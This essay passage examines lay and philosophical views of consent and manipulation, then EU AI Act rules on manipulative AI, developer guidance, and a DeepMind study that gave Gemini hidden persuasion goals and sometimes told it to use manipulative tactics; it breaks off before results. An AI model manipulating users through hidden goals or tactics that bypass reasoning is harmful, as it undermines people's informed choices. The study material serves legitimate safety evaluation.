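Sommers's comparison of Kevin's lie with his blackmail was about sex, and the two versions differ in more than his method. The deceived Ann wants to sleep with him, whereas the blackmailed Ann accepts sex only to protect her secret. Some of the gap in consent ratings could therefore arise because people expect sex, unlike other acts, to be wanted and not just accepted as a means. Repeating the comparison with an act that people usually accept as a means, such as signing a lease or having an operation, would test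 this. If blackmail lowered the ratings just as much there, the difference between lies and threats would not depend on what people expect of sex.

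## When a lie is judged immoral but the contract is left standing

In one of Sommers's stories, a homeowner hides a termite problem from a couple who would not have bought the house if they had known. Most participants thought the couple had consented to the sale, but this does not show that they wanted the couple to have to keep the house.

Someone asked "Is the consent valid?" may not distinguish between whether the lie was wrong, whether the deceived person consented, and whether that person should be able to undo the deal. They might answer "no" because they think the seller behaved badly or the couple should get their money back, without having a view about consent itself.

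A person can consent to a deal and still have the right to undo it. Many shops let customers return a coat within a month for any reason, and a customer who does so still consented to buy it. Contract law gives victims of fraud a somewhat similar power. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) explains that the common law allows a person to void a contract that someone tricked them into making. Lawyers call such a contract voidable, meaning that it stands until the deceived person chooses to undo it (rescission). If the couple decide they want the house despite the termites, they can keep it.

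Defenders of the standard view can reply that the law lets the couple rescind because the lie made their consent defective. That may be a reason, but Posner's argument about deterring fraud is another, and it would apply even if their consent was good. The right to rescind is part of a decision rule, which governs what courts do after a lie, so it need not match the conduct rule that forbids sellers to lie. Support for rescission is therefore weak evidence about what people think of consent.

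### Nine lies in a negotiation

In *Does It Matter What People Lie About?*, Jung, Krebs and Leszczyńska (2026) had participants read nine short stories in which one business lies to another while negotiating, and the two then sign a contract. For each story, participants judged separately whether the liar's behaviour was immoral or morally acceptable and whether the deceived party should have a right to void the contract. The participants were 830 students at the University of Siegen in Germany, mostly of business subjects, and 885 people recruited online in roughly equal numbers from Germany, Italy and the United States.

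The answers depended on what the lie was about. When a seller lied about how well a machine performed, 86% of the German students would have allowed rescission. When a buyer lied about the most he was willing to pay, only 12% would have. The online samples showed a similar spread, with 80% of Italians, for example, allowing rescission for the lie about performance and 7% for the lie about price. Hardly anyone treated all lies alike. Of about 1,700 participants, 19 thought all nine lies were immoral, and five would have allowed rescission for all nine.

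In every sample, people were more willing overall to call a lie immoral than to let the victim out of the contract. The table shows where this difference was statistically significant.

| What the lie was about | Germany | Italy | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the machine performs | No | No | No |
| The most the buyer would pay | No | No | No |
| How many machines the seller has in stock | Yes | Yes | Yes |
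| A rival buyer whom the seller invented | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Being a fan of a football club | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A rival offer that the buyer made sound better than it was | Yes | Yes | No |
| Having to catch a flight | Yes | Yes | No |
| A company policy that supposedly rules out changes | Yes | No | No |
| Whether safety rules forbid a feature | Yes | No | No |

The answers about morality and rescission agreed for the lies about performance and price. Most people thought the lie about performance was immoral and would have allowed rescission, while most thought the lie about price was acceptable and would not have allowed it.

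The Americans' answers about the invented rival buyer are the best evidence that people distinguish whether a lie is immoral from whether it justifies rescission. The Americans were about as likely to call this lie immoral as the lie about performance, but their odds of allowing rescission were only about a third as high. If people supported rescission simply to express disapproval, they should have supported it about equally for both lies.

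Germans were the most likely to judge that a lie was immoral but should not undo the contract. Italians gave this answer about as often, and Americans much less often. National law doesn't explain this pattern, because German law makes it easiest of the three for victims to void a contract. They can do so if an intentional lie about a fact led them to make the contract, even if the lie was harmless. On the prevailing interpretation, all nine lies would qualify. American law generally also requires that the lie was important and that the victim was justified in relying on it.

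### Why people might condemn a lie but keep the contract

Jung and colleagues suggest that people consider harm. A machine that performs badly costs its buyer money, while a salesman who pretends to support the buyer's football club probably does not. People may also accept some lies as a normal part of bargaining, or think cancelling the whole contract is too drastic. These suggestions are reasonable, but the researchers did not measure how harmful or how common participants thought each lie was.

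The lies also seem to differ in whether the truth would have prevented a deal. A seller who discovered that the buyer could pay more would presumably have asked for more, not walked away, so paying the seller the difference would make more sense than cancelling the contract. Italian law lets victims void a contract only if they would not have made it had they known the truth, and upholds it if they would have agreed to different terms. Participants could only say yes or no to rescission, so some who said no may have wanted the liar to pay compensation instead.

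This makes it harder to compare the results with Sommers's, because all the lies in her consent ratings were about known deal-breakers. Few people would let a seller rescind over a lie about the buyer's maximum price, but that doesn't show people would refuse to let Marvin or Ellen undo something the two would never have agreed to had they known the truth.

The researchers put the two questions next to each other so that participants would distinguish between them. This may have led some people to give different answers just because they were asked two questions. Such a tendency should also have separated the answers about performance and price. It did not, but those answers were so close to the top and bottom of the scale that there was less room for a difference.

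### When the contract contradicts the lie

Furth-Matzkin and Sommers did ask about consent, in cases where the victim has signed a document that contradicts the lie. In their first study, William buys a car and enrols in a payment plan called "Frank's No Fee Financing". The salesman tells him there are no fees, but the contract, which William doesn't read, includes a $2.99 fee with every payment. He would not have enrolled had he known. The researchers showed this story to 57 people without legal training and 57 students and alumni of Harvard and Yale law schools.

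| Statement | Laypeople who agreed | Legally trained people who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A court would probably require William to pay the fees | 84% | 51% |
| William consented to paying the fees | 62% | 38% |
| It is fair to require William to pay the fees | 32% | 21% |

At least 30% of the laypeople must have agreed that William consented but not that it was fair to make him pay. So people can think that someone consented without thinking that he should bear the cost. The first statement differs from both of these because it is about what a court would do rather than what it should do.

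The second study used the same lie in every version and varied only the contract. Jennifer enrols in a plan that the salesperson says will save her money, and later discovers a fee of $2.99 every two weeks. The contract, which she hasn't read, mentions the fee in one version but not in the other. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' agreement that she consented to the fee averaged 4.8 when it was in the contract and 1.6 when it was not. When asked what they would do in her place, 73% of those who read the first version said they would put up with the fee, compared with 15% of those who read the second. Legal action was mentioned by 10% of the first group and 57% of the second.

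Even allowing for the different scales, the rating of 1.6 is much lower than most of Sommers's ratings for people deceived about a deal-breaker. This is less surprising if people think that consent survives a lie but covers only what the person agreed to. Nobody had told Jennifer about the fee, in speech or in writing, so she could not have agreed to it. It is surprising how much difference an unread sentence makes. Participants seem to have thought that she agreed to whatever was in the document, even where it contradicted what the salesperson had told her.

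A third study, with 151 participants, tested whether the lie mattered once the fee was in the contract. Some participants read about a seller who lied, while others read about customers who had assumed there was no fee. Across all the stories, the lie had no significant effect on ratings of consent or fairness when the contract stated the fee. One story concerned a phone plan limited to 1,000 minutes a month. Ratings of consent, fairness and related matters were combined into a score from 1 to 7 for how far the customer was bound to pay. Among participants who read this story first, the average was 4.9 with the lie and 4.8 without it when the contract mentioned the limit. It was 2.1 when the seller lied and the contract did not mention the limit.

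This comes close to the comparison missing from Sommers's earlier studies, between agreeing after a lie and agreeing without one, but the customers who heard no lie were also mistaken about the fee. With about 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect.

People can expect a court to enforce a contract even when they think it should not, which partly explains the apparent conflict between these results and the strong support for rescission that Jung and colleagues found. But this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since the lie did not significantly change the fairness ratings either. A written warning may make people less willing to release the victim from the contract, even if they know that hardly anyone reads such warnings.

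In the fourth study, some participants read that in William's state, a court might release a person from a contract if they had relied on a seller's deceptive statement. Of these participants, 52% said they would take legal action in his place, compared with 15% of those who had not read this. The information also changed what people expected a court to do. Its effect on their ratings of William's consent was barely statistically significant and, in standardised terms, about a quarter as large. So people can learn that the law may release someone from a contract without much changing their view of whether that person consented.

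Furth-Matzkin and Sommers say that people who believe such contracts are binding are mistaken about the law. They cite many decisions in favour of deceived customers, including one in which Wyoming's supreme court said that a fraudster "cannot close the lips of his innocent victim" with a contract term. But they based one of their stories on a case that the customers lost. A loan officer had told borrowers that the penalty for repaying their mortgage early would last two years, but the contract said five, and a federal appeals court held that they should have read the contract. Laypeople may be too pessimistic about the courts, but cases like this give their pessimism some basis.

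### What each side of a deal knows

The parties to a contract may disagree about consent even if neither has lied. In *Consent and Disagreement*, Bagchi (2023) argues that this happens because "consent" is ambiguous and each side adopts the meaning it can apply with the facts it has. For example, Gita rents 100 chairs from Finn for an event, and the government then limits events to 50 people. Gita knows what she assumed when she ordered the chairs, and she doesn't feel that she agreed to pay for 100 of them in a pandemic. Finn knows only that she ordered them. Contract law mostly favors Finn, because his conception of consent requires fewer facts.

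This is a plausible account of honest disputes, though Bagchi supports it with research on how people estimate probabilities rather than an experiment on consent. It applies less well to fraud. The seller of the house knows about the termites and that the couple would care, so he cannot say that he had only their signatures to go on.

The account also suggests that people who give consent should be more willing than others to say that their consent does not bind them. Participants who imagined being Jennifer were in that position, yet most of them would have paid the fee when the contract mentioned it. However, they may have thought that she was not really bound, and would have paid only because they expected to lose in court.

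### The house with termites

Termites are a defect in the thing sold, like poor performance in a machine. If people judge the two cases alike, about four in five would let the couple undo the sale. The typical layperson would then think that the seller acted wrongly and that the couple consented but can still return the house. This position is coherent, and it makes the high consent ratings seem less harsh toward victims. It would also mean that lies about a product's quality can justify rescission without defeating consent.

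But no study has shown that the same people hold all three views. Sommers asked participants about a couple buying a home, while Jung and colleagues asked theirs about companies buying machines and did not ask about consent. They suggest that the nature of a lie may affect the gap between moral and legal judgments independently of consent, but testing this would require measuring consent.

Researchers could test this directly by giving the termite story to several hundred people and asking whether the lie was wrong, whether the couple consented and whether they should be able to undo the sale. Some participants should answer only one of these questions, to check whether asking them together makes the answers differ. The researchers could vary whether the seller tells the truth, lies about termites or invents a rival buyer, and whether the couple would otherwise have refused or just paid less.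 They could also let participants choose a partial refund instead of rescission, and mention the termites in the fine print of some contracts. They should vary the sex of the buyers too, since *Gender and Deception* (Klass and Wilkinson-Ryan, 2023) reports preliminary evidence that people think it somewhat worse for men or firms to deceive women than to deceive men.

The most informative version would add an innocent third party, like Melanie in the story about the bracelet. Suppose the couple traded their old flat for the house, and the seller has since sold the flat to a woman who knew nothing about his lie. People who think the couple never consented should be inclined to make her return the flat, while people who think the couple consented but deserve a remedy against the seller should let her keep it and make him pay.

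## What manipulation is, and why it can occur with valid consent

Even if the couple who bought the house with termites consented to the sale, it would be natural to say the seller manipulated them into it. Many medical ethicists would deny that both can be true, because they hold that manipulation makes consent invalid. Whether they are right depends partly on what manipulation is.

### Five accounts of manipulation

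Hardly any everyday manipulation bypasses the other person's reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, although that is the simplest account of what manipulation is. A teenager whose friends pressure her into smoking thinks about what they will say if she refuses, and decides accordingly. The simple account would fit subliminal advertising if it worked as well as people fear. A message too brief to notice could then make you buy a Coke without your judgment playing any part, and that would clearly be manipulation.

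A looser definition that counted any influence that avoids conscious deliberation as manipulation would cover too much. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, notes that people often accept what a credible source tells them without deliberating, so under this definition a stranger who gave you directions would be manipulating you. Graphic smoking warnings work largely through emotion, but they aren't obviously manipulative, even when they tell smokers nothing new.

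On the trickery account, a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Robert Noggle proposed a version of this account in 1996. A belief is faulty if it is false, and an emotion is faulty if it does not suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago gives Othello both a false belief that his wife is unfaithful and unwarranted jealousy. On this account, lying is one of several kinds of manipulation.

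Defenders of this account disagree about whether "faulty" means faulty in the manipulator's view or actually faulty. The philosopher Anne Barnhill describes Janice, who has booked a holiday in New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous, and he spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should. Janice cancels the trip. On the first view, Mike is not manipulating her. On the second, the answer depends on how guilty she ought to feel.

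Nagging is a counterexample to both versions, because a parent who finally buys a phone for a nagging teenager may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions. Klenk gives another counterexample, in which a company's software shows visitors different versions of a web page and automatically keeps the one that sells most. That page may mislead customers or wear them down, although nobody at the company intended to trick anyone.

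Nagging is easier to explain if manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor has made clear that she will be upset if he doesn't. He isn't convinced he needs it and could refuse, but refusing would be awkward. However, some pressure seems harmless. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, describes an app that uses peer pressure to help people quit smoking. Cohen considers this persuasion because the users know what the app is doing and share its goal.

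Not all manipulation involves pressure, since Iago manipulates Othello by tricking him. Most defenders of the pressure account claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Other philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, but that doesn't explain why the two belong together. Noggle has recently suggested that both work by getting people to make mistakes. On this view, someone who gives in to pressure makes the mistake of acting against their better judgment. But a person who gives in to a sulking friend may have correctly judged that a peaceful evening was worth it.

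Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making, in a way the person is not aware of and could not easily discover. One way is to lie. For example, someone who wants their partner to clean the house could falsely say their mother is coming to visit. But a manipulator doesn't have to say anything false. Susser and colleagues think it is plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level so that people will choose it, though the benefits might justify it.

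This account separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are normally open. The obvious objection is that Janice can see exactly what Mike is doing. Susser and colleagues reply that people who seem to manipulate openly have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. They add that someone who knows about an influence can allow for it when deciding. But Mike doesn't try to hide anything, and Janice's awareness doesn't make her feel less guilty. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, also objects that on this account a victim could end the manipulation just by noticing it. This suggests, implausibly, that preventing manipulation is partly the victim's job.

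Klenk instead defines manipulation by what the manipulator doesn't care about. On his account, a person sets out to manipulate someone if and only if:

1. they aim to get that person to do, think or feel something by some method; and
2. they disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Manipulators would have used the same method even if it had revealed no such reasons. They need not want to mislead anyone, so this account can cover the company with the web page. It also explains why we often can't tell from the words alone whether someone is manipulating. As Klenk observes, "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation.

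The indifference account has counterexamples too. A job applicant usually chooses a suit because it will make a good impression, without caring whether it reveals a reason to hire her. By Klenk's definition she is manipulating the interviewer, yet Klenk says that dressing up for an interview does not look like manipulation. He could accept that it is manipulation, since he thinks manipulation is often permissible and that many parents do it, but then calling something manipulative would no longer be much of a criticism.

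The definition may also fail to cover what Mike does. Klenk counts Janice's story as manipulation, but Mike may believe that her parents' fear is a good reason for her to stay at home and that guilt will make her appreciate that reason. If so, he is not indifferent to whether his method reveals reasons.

The table applies the five accounts to Marvin's surgeon, to Mike, and to a surgeon who quotes the survival rate only because it gets more patients to agree.

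| Manipulation is ... | Lying to Marvin about his insurance | Mike's guilt trip | Choosing the "90% survive" phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | Yes, on the looser version |
| Trickery | Yes | Only if Janice's guilt is faulty | Disputable |
| Pressure | No | Yes | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indifference to revealing reasons | Yes | Depends on Mike's motive | Yes |

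Given results like these, Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we call an influence manipulative when it is apt to compare the influence to operating a machine. How apt the comparison is depends on features that vary by degree, such as how hidden the influence is and how much it exploits someone's weaknesses. His view fits the variety of cases better than any single definition, but it helps less with borderline cases.

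### Why manipulation and invalid consent come apart

Valid consent gives another person permission to do something. Manipulation concerns how one person tried to influence another, so there is no obvious reason why it should always make consent invalid.

Suppose Mike wants to borrow Janice's car and spends the weekend reminding her of everything he has done for her. She sees what he is doing and resents it, but she gives him the keys. On several of the five accounts he has manipulated her, yet her consent is valid and he is not stealing the car. She could have refused, though the weekend would have been unpleasant. If guilt of this kind made consent invalid, many people would be stealing when they borrow from relatives who feel obliged to lend.

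A medical ethicist might reply that hospitals are different. The patient who took the drug to avoid upsetting his doctor is ill and depends on her, so it is more plausible that he did not validly consent. But this suggests that validity depends on how hard the influence is to resist, not on whether it is manipulative. According to *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, most scholars think that steering people's choices is compatible with their autonomy under certain conditions. The debate has settled on three: that the influence is easy to resist, transparent and rational. Mike's guilt trip is transparent and fairly easy to resist, although it may not be rational. Someone could still hold that manipulation invalidates consent when it is strong enough or well enough hidden, but this concedes that some manipulation does not invalidate consent.

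The usual argument that manipulation invalidates consent is that it undermines autonomy. But Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that a person can be fully autonomous while someone else manipulates them. Sarah Buss similarly argues that manipulators typically rely on their targets to make their own choices. The best reply is that false beliefs and pressure make it harder for people to achieve what they have autonomously decided to pursue. This is convincing in Marvin's case, since he wanted an operation he would not have to pay for, but less convincing in Janice's, since she knew what she was lending, to whom and why.

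Manipulation can also make no difference to a person's decision. Suppose a surgeon sulks to get a patient to agree to an operation, not knowing that she decided the day before to have it. The surgeon has acted manipulatively by Klenk's definition, which depends on what he was trying to do, not on whether it worked. Susser and colleagues would call it at most an attempt, because on their account manipulation has to succeed. The patient's consent is valid either way, because she had already made up her mind.

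In other cases, nobody asks for permission. Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in online advertising who has not planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. Klenk thinks the advertisers are manipulating her. They may have needed her permission to collect her data, but they did not ask for permission to change her mind, so there is no consent whose validity we could question.

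Moti Gorin gives a more disturbing example. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her alcohol and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he is open about wanting her to relapse. She relapses, and he gets the promotion. He has treated her appallingly, but the wrong is not that he did something to her without valid consent, so even a good theory of consent would not rule out his behavior.

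Consent can also be invalid without manipulation. If a man credibly threatens to shoot a woman unless she has sex with him, her consent is invalid even if he has told her nothing false. Susser and colleagues would classify this as coercion rather than manipulation, because he restricts her options openly. Klenk allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation, so on his account the example shows only that consent can be invalid without deception. A patient with advanced dementia is a clearer case. Her doctor might explain a procedure honestly, and she might say yes, but she cannot validly consent if she cannot understand the explanation.

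### What laypeople think manipulation is

Sommers asked people whether Ellen consented to sleep with Frank and how wrong his behaviour was. She did not ask whether he manipulated Ellen, so her results do not show that people think he didn't. Sommers writes that her stories portray someone using deceit "to manipulate the other party into acceptance", and her participants might well have agreed.

The psychologists Magda Osman and Christos Bechlivanidis have studied what people believe about influences they are not aware of. In *Overstepping the boundaries of free choice*, Osman first asked 399 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia for examples from their own lives in which psychological research on the unconscious had been used to influence them. Common answers included subliminal advertising, jingles, goods placed at eye level and targeted political advertisements, according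 to Medical Xpress (2019). Two more groups, of 198 and 100 people, then rated some of the examples. They thought conscious control outweighed unconscious influence in political cases, and the reverse in therapy.

A larger study, *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, asked 961 people in 27 countries to describe a time they suspected someone had manipulated them without their awareness. Marketing accounted for 45% of the examples, research and the media for 11% each, and politics for 3%. Participants believed they had kept some free choice even if the manipulation had occurred. This belief did not reliably vary with the kind of example or with where participants lived, their age, their education or their politics.

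*Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness* reports three studies, with 222, 377 and 283 participants. People suspected manipulation most in research and therapy when they considered it in general, but most in the media and marketing when they considered their own experiences. *Impact of personalizing experiences of manipulation outside of awareness on autonomy* (2024) notes that previous studies found only a weak association between believing in manipulation outside of awareness and judgments about free will.

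These results suggest that people see manipulation as compatible with consent, because they closely relate free choice and consent. After Kevin's lie, Sommers's participants rated Ann about as highly for choosing freely as for consenting. But someone who thinks a jingle left them free to choose may just think jingles don't work very well. The questions were also about influences people aren't aware of, so the answers may not apply to guilt trips. And people were often judging their own freedom, which they have a motive to defend. Osman, in *Free Will*, suggests that this motive is stronger when more is at stake. In the voting booth, for instance, people are more likely to think nobody is manipulating them or that they are immune.

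Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018), in *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, asked more directly what makes an influence seem manipulative. They had 403 Americans imagine someone swaying them to vote against their mayor, and another 428 imagine a phone app getting them to eat more healthily. They varied whether the influence came with reasons and whether its source shared the participant's outlook. Participants then rated how manipulative the influence was from 1 to 100.

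In both stories, people thought the influence was less manipulative when it came with reasons. We can't tell why from the app story, because the app that gave no reasons flashed subliminal pictures of healthy food, so its influence was also hidden. The voting story is a better test because its versions differed only in whether the person gave reasons, and participants still found him more manipulative when he gave none. The hidden-influence account doesn't predict this, but we would expect it if people care whether an influence engages their reason or reveals reasons to them.

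People also rated the same influence as less manipulative when it came from a close friend who shared their worldview than from an acquaintance whose worldview they didn't know. In a follow-up study, a shared worldview clearly lowered the ratings, but the effect of familiarity alone was not statistically significant. None of the five accounts mentions who is doing the influencing. A defender of the indifference account could say that we expect people who share our outlook to care about our reasons. This explanation fits the interviews about nudges in *Under consumers' scrutiny*, where only a minority of interviewees worried about manipulation, mainly when the nudge was for marketing or the intention behind it was not in their interest.

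People can also be wrong about whether anyone is trying to influence them. In five studies, Khon, Johnson and Hang (2020), in *Lay Theories of Manipulation*, found that people who are more motivated to make sense of their surroundings see persuasion by marketers even where there is none. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, suggest that surveys of laypeople may reveal little about what manipulation is or why it matters if it is a technical concept that takes some expertise to grasp.

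No study seems to have asked the same people both whether a person consented and whether that person was manipulated. In Niker and colleagues' study, the more manipulative participants found an influence, the more objectionable they tended to find it, with correlations of 0.62 in the voting story and 0.55 in the app story. But Sommers's consent ratings stayed high even when participants strongly condemned the liar. So the people who condemned Frank would probably also have called him manipulative, while still saying that Ellen consented.

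## How law, developers and evaluations define manipulation by AI

Philosophers can leave the definition of manipulation unsettled, but regulators and AI companies have had to choose one. Their definitions differ enough that the same conversation can count as manipulation under one and as ordinary persuasion under another.

### The European prohibition

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some practices outright. The first ban is in Article 5(1)(a), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*. It makes it illegal to market or use an AI system if four conditions hold:

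1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or have that objective.
3. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. This causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

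Suppose a chatbot that discusses surgery with patients at Marvin's clinic falsely tells him that his insurance will pay. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain how each condition might apply to a case like this.

Giving Marvin false or misleading information can be a deceptive technique even if nobody at the clinic wanted to deceive him. The word "purposefully" in the first condition does not require a human with bad intentions. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people gave it better ratings during training when it used them. The Commission says that hallucinations, which are falsehoods a model generates by accident, may fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if the system is neither intended nor used for sensitive purposes. Health is one of the Commission's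 examples of a sensitive purpose, so the clinic would struggle to rely on this exception.

The original proposal for the Act covered only subliminal techniques. Amendments from the European Parliament led to the addition of the other two kinds, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Without those two kinds, the ban would not apply to the clinic's chatbot, because Marvin can read its lie in plain text.

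The third condition resembles Dougherty's test for deal-breakers, because both depend on what the person would otherwise have decided. But Dougherty asks about the individual, whereas regulators would normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would respond. The European Commission takes this standard from consumer law, where the average consumer is someone reasonably well informed and careful. A dating assistant that hid Chloe's military career from Victoria might pass this test, since the average person may not mind dating a soldier. However, the Commission lets authorities consider a particular individual when the manipulation is personalised, which could matter a great deal for chatbots that store what each user cares about.

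Marvin's case would probably depend on the fourth condition. Financial harm counts, as do physical and psychological harm, and a large medical bill could be significant. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, but the effect on each individual must also be significant. A chatbot that hid a $2.99 fee from a million customers would probably not break Article 5, though it might well break consumer law, which doesn't require significant harm to each person.

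The same condition leaves out of the ban some influence that nearly everyone would call manipulative. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission thinks this is allowed because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. So Article 5 covers only the manipulation the EU wants to punish, and a company can comply with it while still manipulating people.

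Fines for breaking the bans run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is one reason the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. Its guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The bans took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August, but another article in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series, from early 2026, found that no authority had yet announced action under them.

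In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act. The changes included two new prohibitions in Article 5, which have applied since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The ban on manipulation remains in force.

### Lawful persuasion and the user's consent

The European Commission says companies may still use lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives people relevant and accurate information, and helps them evaluate it. Persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Manipulation is mostly covert and often exploits psychological weaknesses, usually for the manipulator's benefit and at the other person's expense.

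Two of the Commission's examples involve software that infers customers' emotions. A company that uses it with customers' knowledge, to give them better support, is persuading them. A company that uses it secretly, to offer higher prices when customers are most likely to buy, is manipulating them. The second company is both more secretive and more selfish, so the examples leave open whether a company that openly uses people's moods to charge them more is manipulating them.

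This is mainly the hidden-influence account of manipulation. But the Commission adds deception, as well as influence that people notice but cannot control or resist, which is closer to the pressure account. Mike's guilt trip is hard to classify under this mixed definition because he is exploiting Janice's guilt, but she can see what he is doing and could probably resist it.

Consent also matters under the guidelines. In one of the Commission's hypothetical examples, an app that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language faster is not manipulative if it is transparent and users make a free and informed choice about whether to use it. Doctors may also lawfully use subliminal techniques in psychological treatment if they meet medical standards and obtain the patient's explicit consent.

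Here people consent to being influenced. Medical ethicists worry about a different kind of consent, in which a patient agrees to an operation *because* someone influenced them. A learner who agrees to subliminal lessons has not agreed to any purchase the lessons might later persuade them to make.

If the company gets people to use the app by telling them that the lessons are ordinary flashcards, both philosophers and laypeople would probably deny that users consented to subliminal ones. If it describes the technique accurately but lies about the price, then on the standard view, anyone who would have refused to pay the real price has not validly consented. Sommers's participants would probably say that the person did consent, as most of them did when the surgeon lied to Marvin about his insurance. So in at least one kind of case, people who disagree about consent may also disagree about whether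 an AI system is manipulating someone.

### What developers tell their models

Article 5 regulates companies and depends partly on harm that may only become clear later, but a model needs guidance it can apply during a conversation.

In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI promised not to allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, or for undermining human autonomy. The commitment doesn't define manipulation, and it is mostly about misuse, such as a political campaign using a model to mislead voters.

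OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The guidance now follows five values, two of which bear directly on manipulation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require a model to be truthful about its knowledge, actions and uncertainty. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

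A chatbot that lied to Marvin about his insurance would violate the first of these values. A truthful guilt trip would be more likely to violate the second, since it usually does nothing to help a person choose. The underlying idea seems to be that manipulation damages a person's judgment, with or without a falsehood. Respecting agency also requires more than avoiding manipulation. A chatbot that gave Marvin a correct but incomprehensible list of risks would not manipulate him, but it would not help him understand his choice either.

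OpenAI also lets developers direct a model's work within limits that OpenAI sets. A shop can presumably use a model to promote its own products, so the question is often how the model may influence people rather than whether it may. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious shortcoming for manipulation, where the difficult cases most need examples. Lying about insurance is obviously wrong, but it is much less clear whether a model may say that 90% of patients survive an operation, rather than that 10% die, because the first phrasing makes people more likely to agree.

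The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude tells it not to influence people with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass their rational agency. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest, but only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also says that if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

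The rule combines several of the philosophers' ideas. Its core is that manipulation bypasses reason. Its condition on emotional appeals resembles Noggle's view that an emotion is faulty if it does not suit the situation. The disclosure test treats secrecy as a warning sign but not as part of the definition. This is sensible because manipulation is not always secret. Mike, for example, would happily tell Janice that he was trying to make her feel guilty.

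### Google DeepMind's evaluation

We cannot know from a written rule how a model will behave or whether it will deceive people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied both questions by running nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro at Google DeepMind. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India.

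The researchers use a definition from an earlier DeepMind paper, El-Sayed and colleagues' *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). It defines manipulation as influencing someone's decision by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion, by contrast, succeeds only if the person still accepts the reasons after scrutinizing them. The definition is closest to the bypassing account because it emphasizes circumventing reason.

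On this definition, manipulation always causes what the researchers call process harm, because it disrespects people's ability to deliberate even if it fails. It may also cause outcome harm by leading people to act against their own interests. The researchers contrast this definition with Article 5, which applies only where significant harm occurs or is likely.

Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the topic with Gemini for at least five exchanges. For half of these participants, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. For the other half, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act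 on it.

The experiments covered three subjects:

- **Public policy.** Participants considered a national issue, such as whether police should use live facial recognition. They could sign a petition and donate some of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group.
- **Finance.** They divided an imaginary $1,000, or a local equivalent, between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to speak to an adviser and invest a small real bonus.
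- **Health.** They chose between two dietary supplements, one more effective and the other with less risk of side effects. They could ask to consult a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end. But participants thought their money was at stake, so their choices are better evidence than survey answers about what they might do.

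### How often the model manipulated, and whether it worked

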